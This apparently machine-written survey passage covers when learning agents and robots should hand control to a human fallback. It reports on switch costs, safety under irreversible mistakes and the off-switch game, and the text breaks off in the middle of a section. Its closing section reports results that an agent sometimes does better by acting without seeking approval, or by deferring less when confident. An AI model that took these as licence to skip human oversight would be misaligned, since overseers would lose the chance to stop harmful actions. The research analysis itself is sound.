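The tasks are also episodic, with each attempt starting afresh under the same test conditions. Danesh and colleagues leave open how a rule should behave when conditions keep changing during a long deployment. In such a deployment, the designer could revise the rule chosen in rehearsal, because every request for help would supply an example of how the real fallback acts. But if the revisions draw only on those requests, they will include no information about the fallback in states where the agent never asks for help. A threshold that was too low at the start could therefore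 stay too low, and having the agent make some requests at random would be one way to detect this.

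## How long a hand-over lasts and what each switch costs

The help rate doesn't measure how often control passes between the agent and a person. Each time a person takes over, she has to stop what she is doing, take the controls and work out what is going on. The switch cost is the time, effort or risk of one transfer, and it is the same whether she then acts for one step or for fifty.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure the burden on the human in time units, where one unit is the time a single action takes:

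burden = L · (number of switches) + (number of human steps).

L is the time one switch takes. An intervention normally involves two switches, one to the human and one back to the agent. Suppose L is 5 and the human acts on 20 steps. If she does this in 20 interventions of one step each, there are 40 switches and the burden is 5 · 40 + 20 = 220 units. Two interventions of ten steps each need only 4 switches, so the burden falls to 5 · 4 + 20 = 40 units, although the help rate is the same.

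Random asking did well in the moved-coin experiment and in YRC-Bench but looks much worse on this measure. If an agent asks for help on each step with probability 0.1, control changes hands on about 2 · 0.1 · 0.9 = 18% of steps. Over 400 steps, the fallback acts on about 40 and there are about 72 switches. With L at 5, the burden is about 400 units, enough time for a person to play the whole episode. A single block of 40 steps would have taken 50 units.

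### Handing back under a stricter condition

Interventions tend to be short when the same test decides both when the human takes over and when she hands back control. SafeDAgger, an earlier method for training robots, uses a classifier to predict whether the robot's next action would differ from the human's by more than a threshold, β_H. The human acts whenever the classifier predicts that it would, and the robot acts the rest of the time. If the prediction hovers around the borderline, control switches back and forth. If the classifier is wrong, the robot may resume control before the human has dealt with the problem.

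LazyDAgger keeps this trigger but changes the condition for handing back. Once the human is acting, the system compares her actual action with the one the robot would have taken, so it no longer needs a prediction. The robot regains control only when the difference falls below a second, lower threshold, β_R. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 avoids constant switching in the same way. During training, LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the human's actions so that the robot gets examples of correct behaviour in a wider range of states.

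Hoque and colleagues tested the two rules on a real robot that had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align its corners and fold it into a triangle. The robot had learned from 20 demonstrations, and a person helped by pointing and clicking to choose its next move. The table gives totals over ten attempts per method, with no learning between attempts. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | No help | SafeDAgger's rule | LazyDAgger's rule |
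|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Switches | – | 53 | 21 |
| Human actions | – | 34 | 43 |
| Robot actions | 119 | 108 | 47 |
| Help rate | 0% | 24% | 48% |
| Burden if L = 5 | – | 299 | 148 |

With L at 5, LazyDAgger's rule would have taken half as much of the human's time, even though its help rate was twice as high. It takes less of her time whenever L is above 0.28. The help rate was high partly because the rule worked. Successful attempts ended sooner, which left fewer steps for the robot.

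The two rules ask for help under the same condition, so the difference in success probably comes from when they hand back. In five of SafeDAgger's eight failures, the robot reached the limit of 15 actions because, as Hoque and colleagues explain, it was making progress, but too slowly. In the other three, it failed to ask for help when it should have. Both of LazyDAgger's failures were also failures to ask for help, which a better condition for handing back can't prevent.

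Hoque and colleagues trained three simulated bodies to run or walk, with programs standing in for the human. LazyDAgger made 79%, 56% and 46% fewer switches than SafeDAgger during training on the three tasks. Its total burden was lower at any value of L in the first task, but only when L exceeded 4.3 and 7.6 respectively in the other two, so SafeDAgger may be the better choice where switching is very quick. In the third task, however, SafeDAgger requested so little help that the body learned less well.

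These results are from 2021 and cover one real task, with ten attempts per method. Longer interventions don't always help. In ThriftyDAgger's ring-threading test, the robot trained with longer interventions succeeded less often when help was available. LazyDAgger also assumes that the task can pause while control changes hands, which is possible for a robot arm above a cloth but not for a car on a motorway.

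This kind of condition would suit an agent that has run past a moved coin. The agent would disagree with the fallback at every step back toward the coin, so the fallback would keep control until it got there.

### Pricing the switch

LazyDAgger's designer has to choose the two thresholds. They can instead follow from the costs. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, add up three costs over an episode:

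total cost = Σₜ [ c_env(sₜ, aₜ) + c_control(dₜ) + c_switch(dₜ, dₜ₋₁) ].

Here dₜ is the party that acts at step t. The first term is the harm or delay that the action causes in the environment. The second is the cost of having that party in control, which for the human corresponds to the query cost. The third applies only when control switches, so the hand-off rule must depend on who was in control on the previous step as well as the current state.

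Let G be the fallback's advantage at the current step, meaning how much lower the expected cost is if the fallback acts instead of the agent. G accounts for any later switches but leaves out the immediate costs of control and switching. Let c be the cost of a step of human control and x the cost of a switch. If the agent has control, it should hand over when G is greater than c + x. If the fallback has control, it should hand back when G is less than c − x. With c = 0.3 and x = 0.2, the agent hands over when G exceeds 0.5 and regains control when G drops below 0.1. The thresholds differ by 2x, so a stricter condition for handing back is optimal whenever switching has a cost.

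Using such a rule requires knowing how each party acts and how the world responds. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues propose an algorithm that learns both over many episodes. It models each step in two layers. First, the choice of driver leads to an action, with probabilities that depend on the driver's habits. Then the action leads to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the environment. The algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for each set of probabilities. Before every episode, it picks the rule that would perform best if the most favourable plausible values were true. If those values are wrong, the algorithm uses data from the episode to correct them.

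The measure of success is regret, the extra cost the algorithm incurs while learning, compared with using the best rule from the start. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues prove that, with high probability, regret grows no faster than roughly √T, where T is the number of steps. Four times as many steps therefore about double the bound, and the average regret per step tends towards zero.

In the test, a car drives along a three-lane road made of cells. The penalty is 0 for entering a clear cell, 2 for entering grass, 4 for hitting a stone and 10 for hitting another car. The machine driver had trained on roads without traffic, where it was close to optimal. The simulated human driver estimates the penalties of the cells ahead with some random error and steers for the lowest. It makes mistakes on an empty road but handles heavy traffic better than the machine. Over 20,000 episodes of ten steps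 each, the algorithm learned to leave the machine in control in light traffic and to switch to the human driver when traffic was heavier. When human control and switching carried no penalty, the algorithm switched to the human driver more often in heavy traffic.

A general-purpose learning algorithm did about as well as the two-layer method when there was one human and one machine. The two-layer method did clearly better with ten human drivers, because it could pool what it learned about the road while learning each driver's habits separately.

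The rule received the traffic level as part of the state, so it didn't have to learn which feature distinguished the situations where each driver was better. An agent heading for a coin that has been moved isn't given that kind of information. The algorithm learned with both drivers present, which the YRC setting rules out. The analysis also assumes that switching doesn't change how anyone drives. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues acknowledge that people often violate this assumption, and a person who has just taken the wheel may well drive worse than one who has been driving for ten minutes.

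### When an override may fail

So far, every attempted switch has succeeded. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Flip-Team*, consider a human who may try to take control and fail, for example because the interface is slow. She and the agent want the same outcome. Let Δ be the expected future cost if the agent keeps control minus the expected future cost if she takes it. An attempt costs her h whether or not it works, and it works with probability p, so its average benefit is p · Δ. The agent should keep control as long as

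Δ < h / p.

In the example, the state of the system is a single number, its distance from a target. All costs are multiplied by the square of this distance, so it cancels out of the comparison. The human's switch cost is h = 0.35. The threshold is 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.5 if overrides succeed 70% of the time, and about 0.39 if they succeed 90% of the time. A less reliable override needs a larger advantage to justify it because the human more often incurs the switch cost without gaining control.

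The agent can also agree to hand over, which costs a further a = 0.2 but always works. Agreement is better than an override when (1 − p) · Δ exceeds a, or when Δ is above about 0.67 at p = 0.7. The agent therefore keeps control when Δ is below 0.5, the human overrides it between 0.5 and 0.67, and the agent hands over by agreement above that. The human gives control back only when the agent's advantage is at least h + a, or 0.55. As in the two-layer model, there is a wide range in which whoever has control should keep it.

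The threshold h / p applies only if p is at least h / (h + a), or about 0.64. If the override is less reliable than that, agreeing is better than overriding whenever a hand-over is worthwhile, so the agent should keep control until Δ reaches 0.55. The paper's theorem instead gives a limit of a / (1 − p), which is about 0.33 at p = 0.4. Under that limit, the team could lose 0.55 to gain 0.4. That can't be optimal, and the theorem seems to omit a comparison between agreeing to hand over and doing nothing.

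Banik and Hovakimyan also simulated a car keeping to its lane. Flip-Team's worst-case cost was 220, compared with 270 when the agent always drove and 223 when the human always drove. Letting the human drive throughout could thus have achieved nearly all of the improvement over the agent.

A companion paper, *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), applies the rule to a simulated four-rotor drone that has to descend to a set height in 30 steps. The "human" is a second controller that corrects errors faster but at a higher cost. The figures are averages over 1,000 runs.

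| Who has control | Total cost | Switches | Human's share of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent always | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human always | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Human when the error is above a fixed limit | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

Flip-Team's cost was 6% lower than when the human worked alone and 11% lower than when the agent worked alone. The paper's conclusion gives these reductions as 35% and 47%, which contradicts its own results.

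The rule with a fixed limit did worse than either the human or the agent alone. The timing of its switches is a likelier cause than the unnecessary switches Banik and Hovakimyan blame, since the rule switched about half as often as Flip-Team. In this model the penalty for a switch grows with the quadrotor's distance from its target, so a rule that waits for a large error calls the human when the penalty is highest.

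The companion paper also redefines p as the probability that the human intervenes. The threshold h / p doesn't fit this definition well. If the human incurs the switch cost only when she intervenes, p multiplies both the cost and the benefit and cancels out, so an intervention is worthwhile whenever Δ exceeds h. A supervisor's distraction makes an intervention less likely, but doesn't by itself make it less worthwhile.

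### Asking too early or too late

When the robot also learns from the help it receives, the timing of the request affects what it learns. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that can hand over once per attempt. The expert then finishes the task, and the robot later trains on the recording. If the robot asks too early, much of the recording shows things it can already do. If it asks too late, the expert may first have to undo a mistake, and the recording may miss part of what the robot needed to see.

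Zhao and colleagues measured the effect by fixing the moment of takeover at six different steps in a simulated task that involves opening a drawer and grasping an object in an unfamiliar position. The robot trained on the same number of expert actions each time, but it later succeeded alone in 42% of attempts when the expert had taken over at the start and in 78% when the expert had taken over at step 80.

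TimelyDAgger looks for that moment with a novelty detector that uses the robot's internal features. It finds the main directions in which these features vary across successful demonstrations, and scores a new state by how much of its features those directions can't account for. The robot asks for help when the score exceeds a threshold γ. After each intervention, the method examines the expert's first few actions and adjusts the threshold:

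γ_new = γ · exp(−β · y).

If the expert began by reversing the robot's last movement, the request probably came too late, so y is +1 and the threshold falls. If there was no such reversal and the robot would have acted much as the expert did, the request probably came too early, so y is −1 and the threshold rises. Otherwise y is 0. With β = 0.1, a threshold of 5 would fall to about 4.5 after a late request and rise to about 5.5 after an early one. Like LazyDAgger, the method compares the expert's actions with the robot's, but uses the comparison to time the next request.

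Zhao and colleagues tested 15 combinations of tasks and pretrained robot models. With equal amounts of expert training data, TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate in 13 of them. In one task, stacking a green cube, it reached 81%, compared with 49% for training on complete demonstrations and 29% for training with "human-gated" takeovers. However, the humans in these simulations were programs, and the human-gated version stepped in according to a fixed rule for failures, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well takeovers by an attentive person would work. TimelyDAgger also did best when a real robot had to plug in a cable, but those results come from selected runs of 30 consecutive trials.

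These experiments measure how useful help is for training, not its downsides in real work. The best moment to ask for help may differ between the two, because a slightly late request can still yield a useful recording for training but may come too late to prevent damage in real work.

Adjusting the threshold also can't fix a signal that responds to the wrong thing, such as the confidence scores that triggered requests mostly at CoinRun's right-hand wall. A fallback that took over at the wall would immediately go left, and the method would correctly classify the request as late. But making the agent ask more readily would help mainly if its confidence had already dipped slightly near the coin, and there was little sign that it had.

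### Managers that avoid frequent changes

A separate program can also learn when to switch. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2023), in *Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human-AI Hybrid Systems*, train a manager that assigns a simulated car to either a human or an automated driver. Fog, darkness or a blocked sensor may impair one driver, both or neither. Training penalizes collisions and frequent changes of driver, but not human control. This treatment of switching and human control is the reverse of that in YRC-Bench.

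Fuchs and colleagues compare the trained manager with one that picks a driver at random, as often as once a second. The trained manager's average reward was up to 127% higher in one environment and up to 390% higher in another, and it avoided up to 26 collisions that the random one did not. The percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on where zero is on the reward scale. Still, the result shows that a manager penalized for changing drivers can still make the important changes.

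In a second system, described in *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (2024), Fuchs, Passarella and Conti go further and let the manager act only when the car breaks a constraint, for instance by going too fast or getting too close to another vehicle. Whoever is driving keeps control until then. The manager's reward for an episode is

R = (1 if the car reaches its goal, otherwise 0) − tanh(δ · Σ ρ_k · c_k),

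where ρ_k is how frequently the car broke constraint k, c_k is the penalty for breaking it, and δ scales the total. The tanh function keeps the deduction below 1. If δ is 1, the weighted sum is 0.3 and the car arrives safely, the reward is about 0.71.

This formula penalizes each intervention by the same amount, whether the manager replaces the driver or leaves the same one in charge. It therefore rewards choosing drivers who will go a long time without breaking a constraint, but doesn't directly discourage switching drivers once a constraint is broken. In simulations of a single road junction, the team's performance was up to about 187% of what the better driver achieved alone. The largest gains came when the two drivers were about equally capable. When one was much better, the manager learned to rely on that one.

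All the drivers in these tests were programs with artificially impaired vision, and they took over without delay. The second system also depends on someone writing constraints that detect the relevant failure. An agent that runs past a coin isn't speeding or about to hit anything, so constraints on speed and collisions wouldn't prompt the manager to reconsider who should be in control.

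## Mistakes that cannot be undone

Most of the agents described so far can try again after a mistake, but a surgical robot that cuts an artery may not get another chance. A CoinRun agent that misses its coin starts another level, and a robot that asks for help too late can ask sooner on its next attempt.

Average reward is a poor measure for tasks where a mistake cannot be undone. Suppose one agent avoids disaster with probability 0.999 on each step and another with probability 0.9999. Their average scores per step differ by less than a thousandth. But over 1,000 steps, the first agent has about a 37% chance of avoiding disaster (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and the second has about a 90% chance. Over 10,000 steps, the second agent's chance falls to about 37%, and the first agent's to about 1 in 22,000.

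In principle, the test V(s, fallback) − V(s, agent) > c still works, because each V accounts for the future reward that a disaster would take away. If a disaster loses 1,000 units of reward and each step of help subtracts 0.05, the agent should hand over whenever doing so lowers the probability of disaster by more than 1 in 20,000. No experiment described so far shows that a signal can measure risk that precisely. Trial and error is not an acceptable way to find out, because collecting direct evidence would mean letting disasters happen.

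One response is to require more caution than the estimated averages justify. *SIGMA* (2026) includes a specification under which language models should accept a worse expected outcome in exchange for less variance when an action might be irreversible. Suppose a safe option is worth 8, and a risky one has a 99% chance of being worth 10 and a 1% chance of being worth −100. The risky option is worth 8.9 on average, but a model following the specification might still choose the safe one. The stated reason is that missed opportunities usually come back, while catastrophes are final. A correct expected value would already include that difference, so a better reason for extra caution is that estimates of small risks are often wrong. If the real risk were 3%, the risky option would be worth only 6.7 on average, less than the safe one.

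### Maximizing the chance of avoiding catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, start from a different objective. On step t, the agent sees an input xₜ and either chooses an action yₜ or asks the fallback what it would do and then does that. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximize the product

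μ₁(x₁, y₁) · μ₂(x₂, y₂) · … · μ_T(x_T, y_T),

which is its chance of getting through all T steps. The steps needn't be independent, because each factor already assumes that the earlier steps went well.

Regret is the logarithm of the product for the fallback's actions minus the logarithm of the product for the agent's actions on the same inputs. If the fallback would avoid an irreversible mistake with probability 0.95 and the agent with probability 0.90, regret is ln(0.95 / 0.90), or about 0.054.

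Plaut and colleagues want both the help rate and total regret to go to zero as the number of steps, T, grows. A help rate of zero would make the agent self-sufficient. Most work in learning theory requires only that average regret per step go to zero, which isn't enough when mistakes are irreversible. Suppose an agent takes a 1% risk of an irreversible mistake on √T of its steps and no risk on the others. Over 10,000 steps it takes 100 such risks and has a 37% chance of avoiding a mistake. Over a million steps it takes 1,000, and that chance falls to about 1 in 23,000, although its average risk per step is ten times lower.

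The agent never observes the payoffs. In reality, one can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The agent learns only from the fallback's answers, so it needs some way to apply an answer to inputs it hasn't asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization":

|μₜ(x, πᶠ(x)) − μₜ(x, πᶠ(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Here πᶠ(x) is the fallback's action for input x, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two inputs, and L is a constant. An action the fallback chose for a similar input is almost as safe for the current one. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks if they are otherwise alike.

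### Why asking less and less can lead to catastrophe

This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an algorithm that asks for help at a rate that falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if it runs for long enough, even if the fallback would never cause one. The only way to avoid this is to keep asking for help on a substantial share of steps indefinitely.

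The proof uses a task with two actions, where each input is a random number between 0 and 1. It divides this range into f equal sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other carries a small risk, and the safe action can differ freely from one section to the next. The risk of the wrong action is zero at the edges of the section and rises to L/(2f) in the middle, averaging L/(4f). Since both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can change there without violating local generalization. The agent therefore can't use the fallback's answer in one section to work out which action is safe in the next.

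In sections where the agent has never asked for help, it can only guess, and it guesses wrong about half the time. More sections mean more guessing, but they also make each wrong guess less dangerous. With as many sections as steps, total regret is only about L/8. Plaut and colleagues instead choose √(QT) sections, where Q is the expected number of requests. Most sections then contain no request, and regret is roughly

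L · T / (8f) = (L/8) · √(T/Q).

If the help rate, Q/T, goes to zero, this grows without limit.

Let L be 1, and suppose an agent makes 100 requests for help in 10,000 steps. The steps divide into 1,000 sections, at least 900 of which contain no request. The agent makes about 4,500 wrong guesses, each with an average risk of 0.00025, so it has about a 32% chance of getting through without a mistake that cannot be undone. For an agent that makes 10,000 requests in 100 million steps, there are a million sections, and the same calculation gives a chance of about 4 in a million. The second agent makes 100 times as many requests, but it asks for help on only 0.01% of its steps, compared with 1% for the first.

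### When the fallback's behaviour can be learned

The constructed task is hard because the fallback's choices follow no pattern. For their positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a class of possible policies that includes the fallback's. The class must also be simple enough to learn, in either of two senses.

The first is a finite Littlestone dimension. If this dimension is d, a learner that saw the right answer after every step could limit itself to d mistakes in total, even if an adversary picked the inputs.

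The second is a finite VC dimension together with "smooth" inputs. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. The class of rules "biopsy every spot above a certain size" has dimension 1. Some rule in the class will biopsy a given spot and another will leave it, but none will biopsy a 3 mm spot and leave a 6 mm one. Inputs are smooth if they don't concentrate too heavily in any region. With smoothness σ = 0.1, a region covering 1% of the space can receive at most 10% of the inputs on average. Cut-off rules like the biopsy ones have an infinite Littlestone dimension, so they need the smoothness condition.

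Either condition also makes ordinary learning possible when no mistake is catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues show that, with a fallback and local generalization, it is enough to avoid catastrophe as well. Their algorithm works as follows on each step:

1. With a small probability, the agent asks the fallback, whatever the input. It then reduces the weight of each candidate policy that disagrees with the answer, and picks one that fits it best. If it doesn't ask, it draws a candidate at random, favouring those with more weight.
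2. The chosen candidate proposes an action. The agent looks through earlier inputs that it found unfamiliar and for which the fallback took that same action. If even the nearest is further away than a set distance, the agent asks the fallback, follows its answer and records it.
3. Otherwise, the agent takes the proposed action.

Suppose the set distance is 0.2 mm, and the fallback has previously left a 3 mm spot alone and ordered a biopsy of a 6 mm one. If the agent proposes leaving a 3.1 mm spot alone, it acts without asking for help, because the fallback made the same choice for a spot only 0.1 mm smaller. If it proposes a biopsy, it asks for help, because the closest spot for which the fallback ordered one was 2.9 mm larger. For a 4.5 mm spot, it asks for help whichever action it proposes. This check is stricter than a plain novelty detector, which would treat the 3.1 mm spot as familiar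 regardless of the proposed action.

The random requests help the agent learn which policy the fallback follows, which keeps the number of wrong actions low. The distance check limits the harm from each wrong action, since the fallback took the same action for a nearby input. If L is 0.01 per millimetre, a wrong action taken within 0.2 mm of that input adds at most 0.002 to the risk on that step.

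The table shows how the guarantee changes with the length of the run when the input is a single number and L is 1. It omits constants and logarithmic factors, so only the trends are meaningful.

| Steps | Set distance | Requests | Help rate | Wrong actions | Total added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 316 | 32% | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 100,000 | 10% | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1 billion | 0.000001 | 32 million | 3.2% | 1,000 | 0.001 |

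A longer run has a lower total risk because the agent uses a smaller set distance from the start. Within any one run, the added risk can only accumulate. (An agent that doesn't know how long it will run can plan for a short run and restart with double the length each time it reaches the end.)

The agent doesn't need to know L, and the space of inputs can be unlimited, although the number of requests grows with how widely the inputs spread. The agent does need a reliable measure of distance. Plaut and colleagues prove that if local generalization fails, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even when the fallback's policy class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are smooth.

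### Actions that change what comes next

In this first model, regret compares the agent and the fallback on the inputs the agent encountered. This misses an important kind of failure, in which a bad action leads to a situation where even the fallback couldn't do well. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". The first action leads to either high reward forever or low reward forever, and nothing indicates which action leads where. The agent can't learn this by trial and error, because it never gets back to the start. Under some definitions of regret, an agent in Hell would still count as a success, because every action available there is equally good.

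They define regret by running the agent and the fallback separately from the same starting state and comparing their total rewards. If the fallback earns 1 per step in Heaven and the agent earns 0 in Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1. They show that an agent can make both its average regret per step and its help rate go to zero, without resets and with infinitely many possible states. In the Heaven or Hell example, a probability q of choosing Hell adds about q · T to the expected regret, so q must also go to zero as T grows.

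The agent now has to earn reward as well as stay safe. A car that stays parked avoids crashes but doesn't take anyone anywhere. The same type of algorithm still works without any change, because the agent never sees the payoffs. Its behaviour doesn't depend on them, so one run satisfies the guarantee for every payoff function that obeys local generalization. A payoff function can represent the chance of reaching a certain group of states as well as the chance of avoiding a crash. The guarantee therefore keeps the agent's chance of reaching those states close to the fallback's, which rules out the parked car if the fallback would have driven.

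The proof splits regret into the loss from the agent reaching worse states than the fallback would and the loss from acting worse in the states it reaches. Together, these losses are at most T + 1 times the total added risk in the earlier model. If that risk is 0.01 over a million steps, the agent loses at most about 10,000 in reward, or 0.01 per step.

Plaut and colleagues' method is also modular, because it can start with any learner that has good enough guarantees when it receives every right answer. They convert this learner into one that receives only the answers it requests, then add the distance check. They believe this is the first such result for an environment with infinitely many states and no resets.

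### Learning which states are traps

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar et al., 2022) uses "irreversible" in a weaker sense, for mistakes that the robot cannot undo but a person can. For example, a simulated robot may knock an object off a table and need a person to put it back. The paper's method, PAINT, lets the robot get stuck, learn from the experience and call someone to reset the scene.

When the person arrives, she also labels each of the robot's recent states as reversible or irreversible. Once the robot is stuck, it stays stuck, so the labels change only once, and she can find that point by repeated halving instead of inspecting every state. In a run of 100,000 steps, she checks step 50,000 first. If that state was still reversible, the robot got stuck later, so she checks step 75,000 next. She needs about 17 checks to label the whole run.

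PAINT uses the labels in two ways. It trains a classifier to estimate the probability that a state is reversible, and the robot requests a reset when the estimate falls below 0.5. It also trains the robot to stay out of irreversible states by assigning them a reward slightly below the lowest the task can give. Because the robot would collect this reward forever, the value of entering such a state is

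(R_min − ε) / (1 − γ),

where R_min is the task's lowest reward, ε is the extra penalty and γ is the discount factor. With R_min = 0, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the value is −10, while the worst reversible outcome is worth 0.

Xie and colleagues tested PAINT on four simulated tasks. It needed about 80 resets to learn to place a mug on a table and 124 to learn to insert a peg, over roughly 3 million steps. Earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many resets. The person supplied 1,021 labels for the mug task and 2,083 for the peg task. In a third task, where a running body could flip onto its back and get stuck, PAINT needed about 750 resets, about as many as a version that received information at every step on whether the body was stuck. Requests became less frequent during training, at least in the two object-handling tasks.

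In the fourth task, a maze with trenches the agent couldn't climb out of, the classifier correctly marked the path to the goal as reversible. But it had learned where the agent normally went, much like a novelty detector, so it marked everywhere else as a trap, including places the agent could easily have left. This helped training because the agent wasted less time exploring. If someone moved the goal, though, the agent would probably call for help as soon as it left its old path.

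PAINT is not enough on its own where even one mistake is unacceptable, because the agent learns about traps by falling into them. In some versions, it also takes random actions after requesting a reset, to collect more examples of being stuck. This made learning considerably faster in the maze, but it could make the damage worse in a hospital.

A designer could train the classifier in a simulator, then use it in deployment to hand over one step before a predicted trap. Xie and colleagues didn't test this, and the classifier would recognize only the kinds of trap that the simulator contained. Their theorem says that if the classifier's error is at most δ in every state, the learned policy can fall short of the best one by up to 2δ · (R_max − R_min + ε) / (1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit exceeds the largest possible total reward once δ reaches 0.005, so the theorem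 gives a useful guarantee only when δ is smaller than that.

An irreversible action isn't necessarily bad, either. PAINT assumes that the best policy never has to enter an irreversible state. That suits a robot practising with a mug, but an agent that sends letters does something irreversible every time it succeeds. Plaut's model avoids this problem because it depends on what the fallback would do, not on whether the agent could return to an earlier state.

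### Measuring closeness in practice

In theory, then, an agent facing irreversible mistakes can end up with almost all the control. Whether this applies to a real agent depends first on how it measures closeness. Two CoinRun images that differ only in where the coin is have nearly identical pixels. If the fallback ran to the right in the first, the distance check would let the agent run to the right in the second and miss the coin. Local generalization could still hold for pixels with an enormous L, but the limit on regret is proportional to L, so the guarantee would be useless. Measuring distance with features that leave out the coin would allow the same mistake.

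The random requests offer some protection. If the fallback jumps for a coin during a random request, every candidate policy that would have run past the coin loses weight, even though the image looked familiar. This works only if the candidates include a policy that goes for coins. A catastrophe may also happen before the agent has asked at the right moment.

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They leave open in the first paper whether standard novelty detectors measure distance as the theory requires, and they say in the later one that the algorithm relies on perfect distances and is "not ready for practical usage". The algorithm also takes a lot of computation. In the first paper's version with smooth inputs, there can be up to (41/ε)ᵈ candidate policies, where ε is the precision of the approximation. With d = 5 and ε = 0.0001, that is about 10²⁸ policies to track.

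In the later paper, the limit on the help rate also falls more slowly when the agent measures distance in more dimensions. It shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions. Ignoring constants, it falls to 1% after 10⁸ steps if n is 1, 10¹² if n is 2, and 10⁴⁴ if n is 10. A CoinRun image has 12,288 dimensions before any compression. These are worst-case limits for an agent that starts with no knowledge, so a real agent might need far less help. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of recorded examples would improve the limits considerably, and most robots in the experiments described earlier began with recorded demonstrations.

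The guarantee also compares the agent only with the fallback. The agent learns to copy the fallback, so it may copy the fallback's mistakes too. Kosoy proved in 2019, as Plaut and colleagues note, that an agent can eventually do better than an imperfect fallback. The proof requires the fallback to take only safe actions and to have some chance of choosing the best one, and it covers only a finite number of states. If the fallback avoids catastrophe with probability 0.9999 per step, an agent that matches it has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 steps. The fallback therefore has to be almost perfectly safe on long tasks with irreversible mistakes, which is hard for a person to achieve.

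## How good the human fallback is

In most of the experiments so far, the fallback was a program that played well and took over at once. A person may choose wrongly, know less about the situation than the agent, or be busy when the request arrives. These factors affect V(s, fallback), so a hand-off rule that suits an excellent fallback can work badly with a tired or inexperienced person.

### Deferring to someone who makes mistakes

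*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. An agent is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human, who knows U, either lets the action go ahead or switches the agent off. The agent aims only to do what is best for the human.

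Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that U is 4 and a 30% chance that it is −6. Acting at once is worth 0.7 · 4 − 0.3 · 6 = 1 on average. If the agent waits and the human always chooses correctly, the harmful action never happens and the average is 0.7 · 4 = 2.8. Waiting gains 1.8, which is the average harm she prevents. In general, the gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0},

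where E means the average over the agent's beliefs and π(U) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human is perfectly rational. It is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

If the human makes mistakes, the result depends on how sure the agent is. The table gives average values for the example above and for a more confident agent, which puts the chance of harm at 5%. In the last two columns, the human is equally likely to misjudge a good action and a bad one.

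| Agent's estimate of the chance of harm | Acting at once | Waiting, human always right | Waiting, human wrong 20% of the time | Waiting is better if she is wrong less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 39% of the time |
| 5% | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 7% of the time |

An agent that is confident about what it should do gains little from letting a human stop it, and it risks losing a lot if the human stops it by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It is clear what the car should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

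In this game, asking the human doesn't reduce utility. If asking reduced utility by c, the agent should wait only if Δ is greater than c. This is the earlier test for handing over, applied to a single decision.

A designer could make the agent defer more by making it less certain than the evidence justifies. In the simulations, this lowered the value the agent produced, and the loss was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff: an agent that is too certain has less reason to defer to an irrational human, and one that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful.

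The argument therefore relies on the agent's uncertainty being accurate. An agent that reasoned this way but was sure its goal was to move right would see no harm in running past a coin, and would expect a human's involvement to add only mistakes.

### When each knows something the other doesn't

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In the main example, a user asks an agent to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The agent writes code that works on one version or the other, again with equal probability, and only the agent knows which. The table shows the value of running the code.

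| | Legacy code, for version 1.0 | Modern code, for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits for approval, the user has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The average across both versions is 1. Suppose instead that the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The user can then infer from a request that the code is modern, and she agrees only on version 2.0. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The best agent therefore sometimes acts without asking the user, even though she is perfectly rational.

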